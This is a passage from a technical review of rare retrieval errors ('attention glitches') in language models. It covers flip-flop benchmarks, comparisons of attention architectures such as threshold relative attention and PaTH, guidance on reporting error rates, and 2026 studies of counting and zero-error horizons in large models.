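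Dilution has become a common explanation for failures on long texts. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) uses it to explain why models fail to find the right document in very large collections. But *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that keeping attention stable is not enough to prevent failures on long texts. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 345 million weights on texts of about 8,000 tokens and tested them on much longer ones. The models in the table share a position encoding but use different kinds of attention. NSA and HiLS are sparse methods, which select a fixed number of text blocks for each query. The entropy column gives the average change in how spread out the attention is.

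| Attention | Change in entropy from 8K to 64K tokens | Finding one fact, 8K | Finding one fact, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.64 | 100% | 0% |
| NSA | 0.31 | 89% | 9% |
| HiLS | 0.20 | 100% | 100% |

NSA's attention stayed nearly as stable as HiLS's, but its accuracy collapsed. As the text got longer, NSA ranked the block with the needed fact first much less often, while HiLS's ranking changed little. Dilution therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the comparison doesn't show which part of NSA fails, because the two methods differ in several ways.

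Hu and colleagues also changed the position encoding while keeping HiLS attention. With RoPE, the model found none of the facts at 16,000 tokens. Applying an adjustment called YaRN, without retraining, raised the share found to 100%, which suggests a fault in how the model handled position. However, YaRN changes both the rotation of the queries and keys and the sharpness of the attention, so this test can't separate their effects.

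Longer training made the model without explicit position encoding more accurate at the training length and less accurate beyond it. Between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, average accuracy rose from 82% to 89% at 8,000 tokens and fell from 42% to 1% at 128,000. Over the same period, the model's internal values showed absolute positions more clearly, which suggests that it had come to rely on positions specific to the training length. A similar process might explain why longer training increased the dense errors on the flip-flop task, but nobody has tested this.

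If a change requires retraining, the tester has to compare sets of replicates. The change should be small. Replacing a Transformer with an LSTM removes the errors, but it changes too much for the tester to identify their cause. Even a targeted design can combine several changes, as *TRA* does in trying to stop content and position from interfering with each other.

### Correct answers from the wrong rule

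A model with a very low glitch rate may still not have learned the intended rule, because any shortcut that agrees with the rule on the test strings gets the same score. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a shortcut in language models tracking objects in boxes. The models read a description of seven boxes, then instructions to add, remove or move objects, and then had to list the contents of one box.

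Tang and colleagues first trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal values. At the last word before the answer in CodeLlama-13B, probes predicted whether an object was in the requested box with almost 90% accuracy. Probes for the location of objects in all the boxes stayed below 30%. The model apparently gathered the relevant information when the question came, rather than keeping a running record of the boxes.

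It handled removals more crudely than the task requires. An instruction to remove the jar from box 2 marked the jar as removed from every box. This caused no errors on the original test, because each object appeared in only one box.

Probes found the removal mark at both the word for the object and the box number. When Tang and colleagues erased it at the box number, the answers did not change, but when they erased it at the object, the removed object often reappeared in the answer. A successful probe therefore shows only that information is present, and showing that the model uses it requires an intervention.

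The shortcut should cause errors that the original test could not reveal. In one new test, two boxes contained the same kind of object and the instructions removed it from only one of them. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the object out of the other box 56% of the time, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B 27% of the time. In a second new test, the instructions removed an object and later put it into a different box. CodeLlama-13B left it out 62% of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B only 1%. Erasing the removal mark corrected about three quarters of the errors in the first new test but only 24% of CodeLlama's errors in the second, so the mark was probably not the only cause of those errors.

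The same approach works for a flip-flop model that has passed its stress tests. If patching suggests that the model takes a weighted vote among recent writes, the tester can build strings in which the last write stores 1 and the 50 before it all store 0. The correct output is 1, but a vote with too little weight on the last write would give 0. Random bits would almost never produce such a string, even in the dense set.

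## Comparing architectures and reporting the result

Two papers from 2025 each used the flip-flop task to compare a new form of attention with RoPE, the position encoding of most current language models. Both new forms made almost no errors. The results for RoPE are harder to reconcile. It got 73% of the sparse strings entirely right in one paper and 40% of the sparse reads wrong in the other. Working out why these figures differ shows most of what a good report of rare errors should contain.

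### Threshold relative attention

In *Understanding Attention Glitches with Threshold Relative Attention*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues attribute flip-flop errors to two weaknesses of ordinary attention. It can't completely remove irrelevant tokens, and a learned preference for certain distances can raise their scores. *TRA*, by the same four authors, describes their remedy in detail.

Threshold relative attention starts with the usual score *s<sub>ij</sub>* between the query at position *i* and the key at position *j*, and drops every position whose score is zero or less. It then measures distance by counting only the positions that remain. The nearest of them has distance 1 and the next has distance 2, however many tokens lie in between. The new score is

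$$s_{ij} + n_{ij}\ln\delta_i$$

where *n<sub>ij</sub>* is this distance and *δ<sub>i</sub>* is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at position *i*. The softmax covers only the remaining positions.

Suppose only the written bits pass the threshold, all with the same score, and *δ* is 0.01. Each written bit then gets 100 times the weight of the one before it, so the latest gets 99% of the attention, whether it is 5 tokens back or 500. A fixed penalty per token can't do this. If each token of distance multiplies the weight by 0.99, two writes 10 tokens apart differ in weight by only about 10%, while a write 500 tokens back loses more than 99% of its weight.

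The researchers trained Transformers with four layers, four heads and a width of 256 for about 20,000 steps of 64 strings each, eight times as many strings as Liu and colleagues used to train their baseline. The table gives the percentage of strings on which each model got every read right (exact match), as a mean and standard deviation over four seeds. The Forgetting Transformer in the fifth row uses learned gates to reduce the weight of older tokens.

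| Position method | Held-out | Dense set | Sparse set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.15 ± 0.0 | 99.97 ± 0.1 |
| Learned position vectors | 100 | 27.4 ± 13.1 | 90.6 ± 5.6 |
| Learned score for each distance | 100 | 41.2 ± 47.3 | 70.5 ± 10.9 |
| RoPE | 100 | 100 | 72.8 ± 1.3 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 100 | 100 | 93.4 ± 4.2 |
| Threshold relative attention | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All the methods tie on the held-out set, but only threshold relative attention scores perfectly on both tails. It had only four runs, so its true share of perfect runs could be as low as 47%.

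No run scored close to the mean in the entry "41.2 ± 47.3". Scores range from 0 to 100, so four runs can have this mean and standard deviation only if two of them got at most 6% of the dense strings right and the other two got at least 58%. Someone who trained this model only once would have thought it either hopeless or fairly good.

### PaTH attention

*PaTH Attention*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, changes how position enters the attention score. RoPE's rotations depend only on the distance between two tokens. PaTH replaces them with a product of matrices that depend on the tokens in between:

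$$\text{score}_{ij} = k_j^{\top}\left(H_{j+1}H_{j+2}\cdots H_i\right)q_i, \qquad H_t = I - \beta_t\, w_t w_t^{\top}$$

The network uses the input to compute the direction *w<sub>t</sub>* and the strength *β<sub>t</sub>*, which lies between 0 and 2. With a strength of 0, the token at *t* does not change earlier keys. A strength of 1 removes the part of each earlier key that points along *w<sub>t</sub>*, and a strength close to 2 nearly reverses that part.

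PaTH suits the flip-flop task well. In the paper's two-layer construction, every written bit has the same key, and each new write erases that key from all the earlier ones. At a read, the latest written bit scores *n*, the maximum length, and every other token scores zero. PaTH therefore doesn't have to separate the latest write from earlier ones by a small difference in position, as the standard construction for Transformers does.

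The networks in the experiment were much smaller than one might expect from the construction, with one layer, two heads and a width of 64. The table gives error rates as percentages. Stick-breaking attention is another recent alternative to RoPE.

| Position method | Held-out | Sparse set | Dense set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6.9 | 40.3 | 0.01 |
| Stick-breaking attention | 9.6 | 38.9 | 0 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 8.3 | 36.3 | 0 |
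| PaTH | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The researchers also trained language models with 760 million weights on 50 billion tokens of web text, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and the other columns are percentage scores. RULER is a set of long-text tests, and in the phone book test, the model must retrieve one entry from a long list.

| Position method | Perplexity, Wikipedia text | Average of six short tasks | RULER, 4K tokens | RULER, 16K tokens | Phone book, 8K tokens |
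|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 19.01 | 52.7 | 35.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Forgetting Transformer | 18.33 | 53.1 | 41.6 | 4.9 | 17.7 |
| PaTH | 18.03 | 54.2 | 44.6 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| PaTH with forgetting gates | 17.35 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 22.6 | 66.6 |

PaTH improves on RoPE in most of these tests, so its success on flip-flops does not make it worse at ordinary language modelling. However, rankings on flip-flops don't always predict rankings on the other tests. The Forgetting Transformer failed the sparse flip-flop test but beat PaTH on the phone book, probably because looking up one entry among many is a different skill from keeping the latest value. When the researchers distilled a finished model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, into a PaTH version, its score rose from 18.1% to 21.9% on a test of mathematical theorems but fell from 82.3% to 77.4% on a programming test.

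### Why the two RoPE results differ

| | *TRA* | *PaTH Attention* |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, heads, width | 4, 4, 256 | 1, 2, 64 |
| Score | share of strings with every read right | error rate, apparently per read |
| Runs | 4 | not stated |
| RoPE, held-out | 100% right | 6.9% wrong |
| RoPE, sparse set | 72.8% right | 40.3% wrong |
| RoPE, dense set | 100% right | 0.01% wrong |

*PaTH Attention* does not define its error rate, but the reported 0.01% suggests that the rate is calculated over reads rather than strings. On the usual dense set of 3,000 strings, a single failed string would give an error rate of 0.03%.

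Whether errors are counted per read or per string makes a large difference to the score. A sparse string has 3.5 reads on average. If errors are independent, an exact-match score of 72.8% corresponds to an error rate of about 9% per read, and an error rate of 40.3% per read corresponds to an exact-match score of about 21%. The two RoPE models are therefore still far apart when measured in the same unit, and the rest of the gap must come from depth, width, training or chance.

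Exact match is harder to achieve on dense strings, which have about 115 reads each. The model without position encoding scored only 0.15% there, but it could have answered most reads correctly. If errors were independent, a model that answers about 94% of reads correctly would get the same score. If each failed string contained only one error, the model would be right on more than 99% of reads. Exact match is a reasonable standard for a task that requires every read to be correct, but it can't be converted into a glitch rate unless the report also gives the number of wrong reads.

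### When errors on the held-out set rule out a glitch

The one-layer RoPE model got 6.9% of ordinary reads wrong, or about one in 14. It had not learned the task, so its errors are not glitches. They even fit the short-memory explanation that Liu and colleagues rejected for their own models. If a model can copy only from the last *k* instructions and otherwise guesses, its error rate on strings with a share *p* of ignores is about

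$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p^{k}$$

| | Held-out, *p* = 0.8 | Sparse set, *p* = 0.98 | Dense set, *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model with *k* = 9 | 6.7% | 41.7% | practically 0 |
| One-layer RoPE model | 6.9% | 40.3% | 0.01% |

The match assumes that the held-out strings came from the usual FFL(0.8), and it doesn't prove that the network works this way. But one number, chosen to fit the held-out column, nearly predicts the other two columns. A memory of about nine instructions is a systematic limit, and the sparse set only makes it more visible.

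It is also unclear whether a one-layer RoPE network can represent an exact solution. The known constructions use two layers, and the first identifies which bits follow a write. PaTH can do this in a single layer because it computes *w<sub>t</sub>* with a short convolution over three neighbouring tokens, which lets it recognize a written bit from the write token just before it. Some of PaTH's advantage may come from this convolution rather than from the product of matrices. A fairer test of rare errors would give RoPE the same convolution, or a second layer, and compare the models once both have perfect held-out scores.

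The PaTH experiment is good evidence that one layer of PaTH can learn what one layer of RoPE did not. It can't show which of two adequate models makes fewer glitches, because the RoPE model wasn't adequate.

### How much evidence supports one error in a million

PaTH's sparse error rate of 0.0001% is the only nonzero figure in its row, and the paper doesn't report how many reads or runs it is based on. A single error on the standard sparse set would give a rate of 0.00028%, so the published figure can't come from one run on that set. It could come from one error across three such runs, or from one error in a larger set of about a million reads.

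Either way, the figure probably rests on very few errors. If it was one error in a million reads, the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 5.6 in a million. The zeros are even less precise, since a perfect score on the standard held-out set is compatible with a glitch rate of up to 1.1 in 10,000, about 100 times the sparse rate in the next column. Reporting a count such as "1 of 1,061,625" instead of "0.0001%" would have let readers calculate the interval themselves without making the table any larger.

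The number of runs matters even more. If these results come from one seed, they say little about the next one.

### State-tracking results from 2026

Researchers have mostly tested newer recurrent architectures on a different kind of memory task, in which each input transforms the stored state instead of replacing it. *Mamba-3* (2026) introduces a state space model that can rotate its state, which lets it follow a value that alternates or cycles. Its main competitor is Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that erases part of its memory under a given key before writing there. On a scale where guessing scores about 0, both models scored 100 on parity, and Mamba-2 scored 0.9. On arithmetic with brackets, Gated DeltaNet scored 93.5 and Mamba-3 scored 87.8.

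In *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, Fujii and Yamakita (2026) found that the ranking of these models depends on the task. They trained each model on sequences of up to 64 steps and averaged the results of three runs.

| Model | Adding numbers modulo 5 | Following swaps of five objects |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3, one block | 99.93% | 0.78% |
| Mamba-3, four blocks | 100.00% | 52.86% |
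| Gated DeltaNet | 84.44% | 100.00% |
| Mamba-3 with their added term | 100.00% | 100.00% |

One-block Mamba-3 did no better than guessing on the swaps. The order of swaps matters, but the state transitions in a single Mamba-3 block have the same combined effect in any order. This failure therefore probably reflects a limit of the architecture rather than a glitch. The rare errors behind the 99.93% accuracy on addition are closer to what a glitch rate measures.

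Fujii and Yamakita report their results with unusual care. They warn that "100.00%" may be a rounded figure, say that they did not match the models' sizes, and plot individual runs as well as means for the longer sequences. But those tests used 512 sequences per length, which is far too few to measure rare error rates. A model that got all 512 final answers right could still have an error rate of 0.6%.

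*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) uses 50,000 new sequences for each length and scores one answer per sequence. Errors therefore cannot cluster within a sequence, and a run with no errors puts an upper limit of 6 in 100,000 on the error rate. The models are identical except for the part that carries information between positions. However, the paper uses only three seeds, and even if all three succeeded, that would show only that at least 37% of runs succeed.

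None of these tasks is a flip-flop task, and a network that solves them perfectly may still forget a stored bit over a long gap. Published flip-flop results from 2026 cover Mamba-2, which Zhou tested on short strings, and the small gated network of Torchet and colleagues. Comparing Mamba-3, Gated DeltaNet and an attention hybrid on the standard sparse and dense sets would take a few GPU-hours per architecture if the models were as small as the 2023 baseline.

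A report on a hybrid should describe its design in detail, because small choices can have large effects. *Mamba-3* tests hybrids with 1.5 billion weights and one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers. These hybrids were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and then had to find one fact in 4,096 tokens. On one version of this test, the basic hybrid succeeded 9.4% of the time, and adding a normalization step to the Mamba-3 layers raised this to 96.0%. The same step lowered the score from 65.9% to 52.4% on a test of extracting information from documents.

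### What to report

Each item in this list would have settled a question that one of the comparisons above leaves open, or that earlier flip-flop experiments raised.

| Item | What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and budget | Distribution, number of strings, steps, and whether strings repeat | One model may have seen eight times as many rare strings as another |
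| Architecture | Layers, width, weights, number format, and extras such as convolutions or normalization | Readers credit the new mechanism with the effect of an extra |
| Tuning | Settings and runs tried for each architecture, and the score used to choose | A tuned newcomer beats a baseline with default settings |
| Realizability | A proof or construction for the depth and length tested, or a statement that none is known | A limit of the architecture passes for unreliable training |
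| Checkpoint | The rule for choosing it, fixed in advance | A lucky moment in training stands for the whole run |
| Errors | Wrong reads and all reads, and failed strings and all strings, for each test set | A score per string looks like a score per read |
| Upper limits | The limit on the glitch rate wherever there are no errors | "0%" looks the same for 500 answers and 5 million |
| Replicates | The number of runs, the share without errors, the median, a high quantile and the worst run | An average describes a model that nobody trained |
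| Failing examples | A few strings with the right answer and the model's answer | Nobody else can check the scoring or look for the cause |

The raw counts are the most important entry, because readers can calculate rates, limits and intervals from them but can't recover the counts from a rounded percentage. The best way to report replicates is a small file with one row per run, listing the seed and the errors on each test set.

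Tuning is the entry that papers most often leave vague, and it is hard to judge from outside. The RoPE models in *TRA* used a rotation base of 500,000, the value from the large language model family Llama 3. The base determines the speed of the slowest rotations. A smaller base might have worked better or worse on strings of 512 tokens, but the results don't show which. *PAR* (2026) takes the scores of two competing models on one of its tasks from an earlier paper, which saves computing time but means that someone else tuned those baselines. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* describes its procedure more clearly, with two learning rates for the parity and permutation tasks.

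### A sample report

Both architectures and all results in the following example report are invented, but the test sets are the standard ones, with 26,508 held-out reads, 353,875 sparse reads and 345,781 dense reads. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals for the share of runs without errors.

| | Architecture A | Architecture B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4 layers, 19.0 million weights, 32-bit numbers | 4 layers, 18.7 million weights, 32-bit numbers |
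| Training | 160,000 new strings from FFL(0.8), 10,000 steps | the same |
| Tuning | 8 settings with 3 runs each, chosen by held-out loss | the same |
| Exact solution | proved for two layers at 512 tokens | the same |
| Checkpoint | last step | the same |
| Replicates | 25, with new data and initialization seeds | the same |
| **Held-out set** | | |
| Runs without errors | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Limit on each run's glitch rate | 1.1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
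| **Sparse set** | | |
| Runs without errors | 21 of 25 (64% to 95%) | 5 of 25 (7% to 41%) |
| Wrong reads: median, third-worst, worst run | 0, 5, 38 | 40, 1,150, 9,200 |
| Glitch rate per million: the same runs | 0, 14, 107 | 113, 3,250, 26,000 |
| **Dense set** | | |
| Runs without errors | 4 of 25 (5% to 36%) | 19 of 25 (55% to 91%) |
| Wrong reads: median, third-worst, worst run | 21, 410, 3,020 | 0, 7, 52 |
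| Glitch rate per million: the same runs | 61, 1,190, 8,730 | 0, 20, 150 |
| **Typical failing read** | last write stores 0, the six before it store 1, model answers 1 | write of 1 followed by 180 ignores, model answers 0 |

When a run makes no errors on the sparse or dense set, a full report would also give upper limits on its error rate, calculated both by reads and by strings.

The architectures tie on the held-out set, with no errors in 50 runs. A is clearly more reliable on the sparse set, where the two intervals don't overlap, and B is more reliable on the dense set. These results suggest that A handles long gaps better and B handles frequent overwriting better. An average over the two sets would hide this difference and would depend on how many strings of each kind the tester included.

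In the failing reads, A seems to give earlier writes more weight than the last one, and B seems to lose the stored bit over long gaps. Two examples aren't enough to establish either explanation, but another researcher could test both within an hour.

### Tuning on the stress set

A stress set works as a test only as long as nobody uses it to make choices. Suppose a researcher tries 40 settings of a new architecture, with three runs each, and keeps the setting with the fewest sparse errors. Suppose also that the settings make no difference, and that each run has a 30% chance of making no errors. The chance that at least one setting has three perfect runs is then

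$$1-(1-0.3^3)^{40} \approx 67\%$$

The researcher would probably report an architecture that never fails, when in fact 70% of its runs do.

Training new replicates of the chosen setting would expose this mistake, because only about 30% of them would be perfect. Testing the three chosen models on new strings would not reveal it, because they are good models that got lucky seeds. The runs used to select a setting should therefore not count towards its result.

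New seeds don't solve the whole problem either. After months of work on the sparse and dense sets, a researcher will have kept the ideas that help with long gaps and crowded strings, and dropped ideas that might have helped elsewhere. To limit this, researchers should develop the architecture on milder sets, such as FFL(0.95) and FFL(0.3), and keep the standard sets for the end. The final test should also include a kind of string not used during development.

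The direction of the bias also matters. Liu and colleagues tuned on the stress sets, which favoured the Transformers, but the Transformers still lost. When a paper proposes a new architecture, the same practice favours the paper's own conclusion.

### Designing for the task and choosing the tail

An engineer could build a network with a one-bit register that stores whatever follows a w and outputs it after an r. It would never make a flip-flop error, but it would be useless for anything else. Real proposals are less extreme, but threshold relative attention and PaTH both contain a mechanism that closely matches the task, as does the LSTM with its memory cell. This isn't a fault, since keeping the latest value is useful, but a perfect flip-flop score should be reported alongside results on other tasks.

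The paper that introduced threshold relative attention also tests models on a harder, related task, in which the model has to return the symbol just before or after the first or last occurrence of a trigger. Models were trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested on sequences of 51 to 500. The model with threshold relative attention scored between 96% and 100% on the four versions of the task, while the Forgetting Transformer, which had come close to solving the original task, scored between 52% and 76%. The same group created both the new task and the new mechanism, so a test by someone else would be more convincing.

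They also trained models with about 100 million weights on Wikipedia articles. At the training length of 128 tokens, threshold relative attention and RoPE tied, with perplexities of 30.04 ± 0.32 and 30.11 ± 0.04. The Differential Transformer, which subtracts one attention pattern from another to reduce noise, had the best perplexity, 29.46, but it had got only 77.8% of the sparse flip-flop strings right. At least at this size, good average prediction doesn't guarantee a low rate of rare errors, so a report needs to include both measures.

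A selective report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. The model without position encoding scored 99.97% on the sparse test set but 0.15% on the dense one, while RoPE scored 72.8% on the sparse set and was perfect on the dense one. Reporting only one of these sets would hide the weakness of whichever model did better on it. Researchers can prevent this by naming their test sets before they train anything and reporting results on all of them, including any on which the new architecture loses.

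## What synthetic error rates say about large language models

Liu and colleagues designed the flip-flop task because they suspected that large language models make the same kind of error. Testing that suspicion is much harder than measuring a glitch rate on FFL(0.98), because nobody can write down a language model's training distribution or easily isolate the internal step that went wrong. Several studies from 2026 test it indirectly by measuring where language models start to fail on tasks nearly as simple as the flip-flop.

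### The 2023 hypothesis and the light-switch test

In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed that attention glitches cause some "closed-domain hallucinations", outputs that contradict information in the prompt. They suggested that a language model adds numbers or parses code with internal components that work like flip-flops. If a component retrieves the wrong value, the final answer may be wrong. They expected such failures to explain a non-negligible share of reasoning errors, but not necessarily false statements about the outside world.

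Liu and colleagues open with examples from OpenAI's models of May 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both added four-digit numbers correctly, but GPT-3.5 gave 84,935,834 + 23,572,898 as 108,008,732 instead of 108,508,732. GPT-4 got that sum right but failed to add two 16-digit numbers correctly. Liu and colleagues picked these sums because the models failed on them, so the examples show that such errors happen but not how often.

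Liu and colleagues also translated the flip-flop task into English. A write became "Alice turns the light on" or "Alice turns the light off", and an ignore became "Bob eats a banana" or "Bob eats an apple". The model had to complete the sentence "The light is turned". They tested five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-NeoX-20B, on 500 strings per length, and included a sample string of length 16 in each prompt so that the models could pick up the pattern. Larger models did better, but all the models got worse as the strings got longer.

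This test is much weaker evidence than the flip-flop experiment. A model that answers all 500 strings correctly could still be wrong 0.6% of the time. The English version also removes part of the difficulty. In a flip-flop string, every ignore comes with a bit that the model could confuse with the stored one. Bob's fruit is never "on" or "off", so a model could get every answer right by repeating the latest "on" or "off".

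Liu and colleagues gave several reasons why they could not test the hypothesis properly. They did not control the models' training data and could not say how unusual the light-switch texts were for the models. A pretrained model also has to work out the task from the prompt, and it can fail to do so for reasons unrelated to memory. On 22 May 2023, for example, they explained the flip-flop rule to ChatGPT with GPT-4, which restated it correctly and solved a short string. Given an input of length 1,000, it took *w* to mean "white" and *i* to mean "ink", and described a drawing procedure.

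Even stating the hypothesis precisely requires difficult choices. A researcher must specify what the network should retrieve, how exact the retrieval must be, and whether the faulty component is one attention head, several heads or something less clearly defined. Even the small flip-flop Transformers often spread the work over several heads and layers.

### The right value inside the network, the wrong one in the answer

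In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 2 to 3 billion weights for a retrieval error close to the one Liu and colleagues had in mind. Their prompts assigned one value to a first key, such as "apple", and another to a second key, such as "banana", with *k* filler tokens after each assignment. The model then had to give the first key's value in a single token.

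They compared the logits of the possible answers to separate two kinds of error, outputting none of the roughly 50 candidate values and outputting the wrong one. Wrong values made up 65% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and the distance. Yet when Qwen2.5-3B output the wrong value at *k* = 256, a probe on its last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. At *k* = 1,024, the model got 0 of 400 prompts right. Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised this to 399 of 400.

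These results support part of the 2023 hypothesis, because the models retrieved a wrong value from their context while the right one was still available internally. But a model that fails on all 400 prompts has a systematic fault, apparently a strong preference for recent values, rather than a sporadic one. The repair is also hard to interpret, because repeating the assignment shortens the distance, which would help under almost any explanation. It also requires knowing in advance which value the question will be about. Karim and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanism explains errors on ordinary documents.

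### The zero-error horizon

Ryoma Sato's *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, from January 2026, replaces random sampling with a complete test of all small problems. For a fixed model and prompt, let *T<sub>n</sub>* be the set of all problems of size up to *n*, and let *C* be the set that the model answers correctly when it always outputs its most likely token. The zero-error horizon is

$$\max\{\,n : T_n \subseteq C\,\}$$

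The results below are for the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, without tools.

| Task | Size of a problem | Horizon | First failure found | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | the larger factor | 126 | 127 × 82 = 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Parity | number of bits | 4 | 11000 has an even number of 1s | odd |
| Balanced brackets | number of brackets | 10 | a string of 11 brackets, which cannot balance | balanced |
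| Graph colouring | number of nodes | 4 | a five-node graph that needs 2 colours | 3 |

The multiplication result covers all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126, while the parity result covers only 30 bit strings. The test includes every problem up to the horizon, so the rule of three is unnecessary. However, the guarantee holds only for the prompt tested, and Sato warns that a model may fail inside its horizon if the wording or context changes.

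The main advantage of the horizon is that the tester doesn't have to choose a range. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the versions with 7 billion and 72 billion weights both get every product up to 20 × 20 right, so a test that stopped there would show no difference, although their horizons are 22 and 42. A test up to 99 × 99 also fails to distinguish the 32-billion and 72-billion versions, which both score 98.6% but have horizons of 33 and 42. Someone still has to define the size of a problem, and ordering products by the sum of their factors, for example, would give different horizons.

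The horizon is unstable because it depends on a single error. If a model with a horizon of 100 changes slightly and gets one product of size 10 wrong, its horizon drops to 9. The 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model has a horizon of 20, longer than the 3-billion model's 15, although it gets more products wrong overall. Across five wordings of the question, the 14-billion model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43. Sato considers this sensitivity useful in a safety alarm and suggests testing several prompts and keeping the lowest horizon.

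The horizon and the accuracy together give some information about the pattern of errors. The 72-billion model got 141 of the 9,801 products up to 99 × 99 wrong. If these errors were scattered at random, the chance of a perfect score up to size *n* would be about (1 − 0.0144)<sup>*n*²</sup>, which falls to one half at a size of 7. The actual horizon was 42, so the errors are concentrated among the larger products. About 90% of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten between 10 and 100, as they would be after a mistake in carrying. GPT-5.2's error on 127 × 82 was also exactly 100. Since a carry is a stored value that later steps need, such errors are consistent with a faulty internal memory, but they don't show that attention caused the fault.

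### Counting capacity

*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) measured how many repetitions of a symbol, as in "a, a, a, a", a model can count before it fails. Dai and Fan later revised the paper, with more models, a stricter test and a different explanation, and retitled it *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026).

| | First version | Revised version |
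|---|---|---|
| Models | 126 variants | 205 models |
| Lengths tested | 16 random lengths around each level | every length in turn, once each |
| Standard for success | average error below 5% | exact answers more often than not |
| Networks examined internally | mainly Gemma 3 27B | six open models with 20 to 120 billion weights |
| Explanation | a limited supply of internal states runs out | later layers fail to turn the stored count into an exact answer |

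In the revised version, every model whose limit the test could determine eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, out of a possible 3,000. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, reached 317, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. The median model failed after using 0.045% of its context window, the amount of text it can accept. When the models are grouped by year of release, the median capacity grew 1.6-fold from the oldest group to the newest, while the median context window grew about 80-fold.

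The share of exact answers typically fell abruptly, from above 80% to below 20%, as the length increased by about a tenth of the capacity. Beyond this point, many answers were off by a constant such as 100, and others were round numbers that had little to do with the true count. These errors aren't glitches, because the model no longer generally gets the task right.

The isolated errors below the limit are closer to glitches. In 284 of 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was a single slip, and the model then went back to counting correctly. A zero-error horizon would have stopped at that slip, while the counting capacity ignores it. The study tested each length only once, so its results reveal little about how often slips occur. For Claude Fable 5, there are 317 answers up to the limit, and even a perfect record would rule out only slip rates above about 1%.

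### Noise that adds up over a long task

Raju and Netrapalli tried to predict the whole curve of accuracy against length. They assume that the real model behaves like a slightly inaccurate copy of an ideal network that solves the task perfectly. The inaccuracy shifts the vector from which the network chooses its next token. This shift grows with the length *c* of the task, because attention picks up a little from each irrelevant token. The answer is wrong if the squared magnitude of the largest shift exceeds a threshold *τ*².

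They give the error *q* independent components, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance *σ*²*c*². The number *q* stands for the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. With *r* = *qσ*²/*τ*² as a measure of noise, the chance that the whole answer is correct is

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\;\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\,\frac{q}{2rc^2}\right), \qquad \gamma(x,y)=\int_0^y t^{x-1}e^{-t}\,dt$$

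where Γ(*x*) is the same integral taken to infinity. For *q* = 2, the squared error has an exponential distribution with mean 2*σ*²*c*², and the formula simplifies to

$$a = 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2c^2}\right) = 1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{rc^2}\right)$$

The table compares this case, at *r* = 1/10,000, with the formula for independent errors. The independent error rate is 0.46% per step, chosen so that the two curves agree at a length of 100.

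| Length | Accumulated noise, *q* = 2 | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | all but 1 in 72 billion correct | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6.1% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Accumulated noise barely affects accuracy on short tasks. As tasks get longer, accuracy drops steeply and then declines more slowly, dividing by about four each time the length doubles. Independent errors cause failures even on short tasks and eventually push accuracy much lower than accumulated noise does.

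Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on three models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with written reasoning turned on. The eight tasks included reversing a list, multiplying, adding binary numbers and solving the Towers of Hanoi. The formula fitted the results well for most of the 24 combinations of task and model, but the assumption that errors are independent did not.

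The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that this model switches between methods of adding as the numbers get longer, so no single pair of *r* and *q* can describe it. The formula fitted when they prescribed a method step by step, but the fitted *q* was only 0.56, which makes no sense as a number of directions. On a task of repeated multiplication and addition, *q* was 13.9 for Flash and 1.0 for Pro, although both models chose from the same possible answers.

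A good fit is therefore only weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. When the researchers let the variance grow in proportion to *c* instead of *c*², the curves fit about equally well, but *q* for Flash on the same task rose to 53. They prefer *c*² because it gives values of *q* that are easier to interpret.

The formula is even less informative about glitches. With about 200 prompts per length, the experiment could not measure error rates much below 1%. On list reversal, Gemini 2.5 Flash also made more errors than the formula predicts on short lists, where the model is mostly right and any glitches would occur.

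### Exhausted states, accumulated noise or failed reasoning

These studies leave three competing explanations for why models fail on long, simple tasks. In the first version of their paper, Dai and Fan compared a model's counting to counting on fingers. They said the model moves through a limited series of internal states and guesses when they run out. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the failures to small errors in attention. They were responding to Shojaee and colleagues, who had suggested in 2025, partly from tests on the Towers of Hanoi, that language models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity.

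The explanations make different predictions for three experiments.

| Experiment | Exhausted states | Accumulated noise | Failed reasoning |
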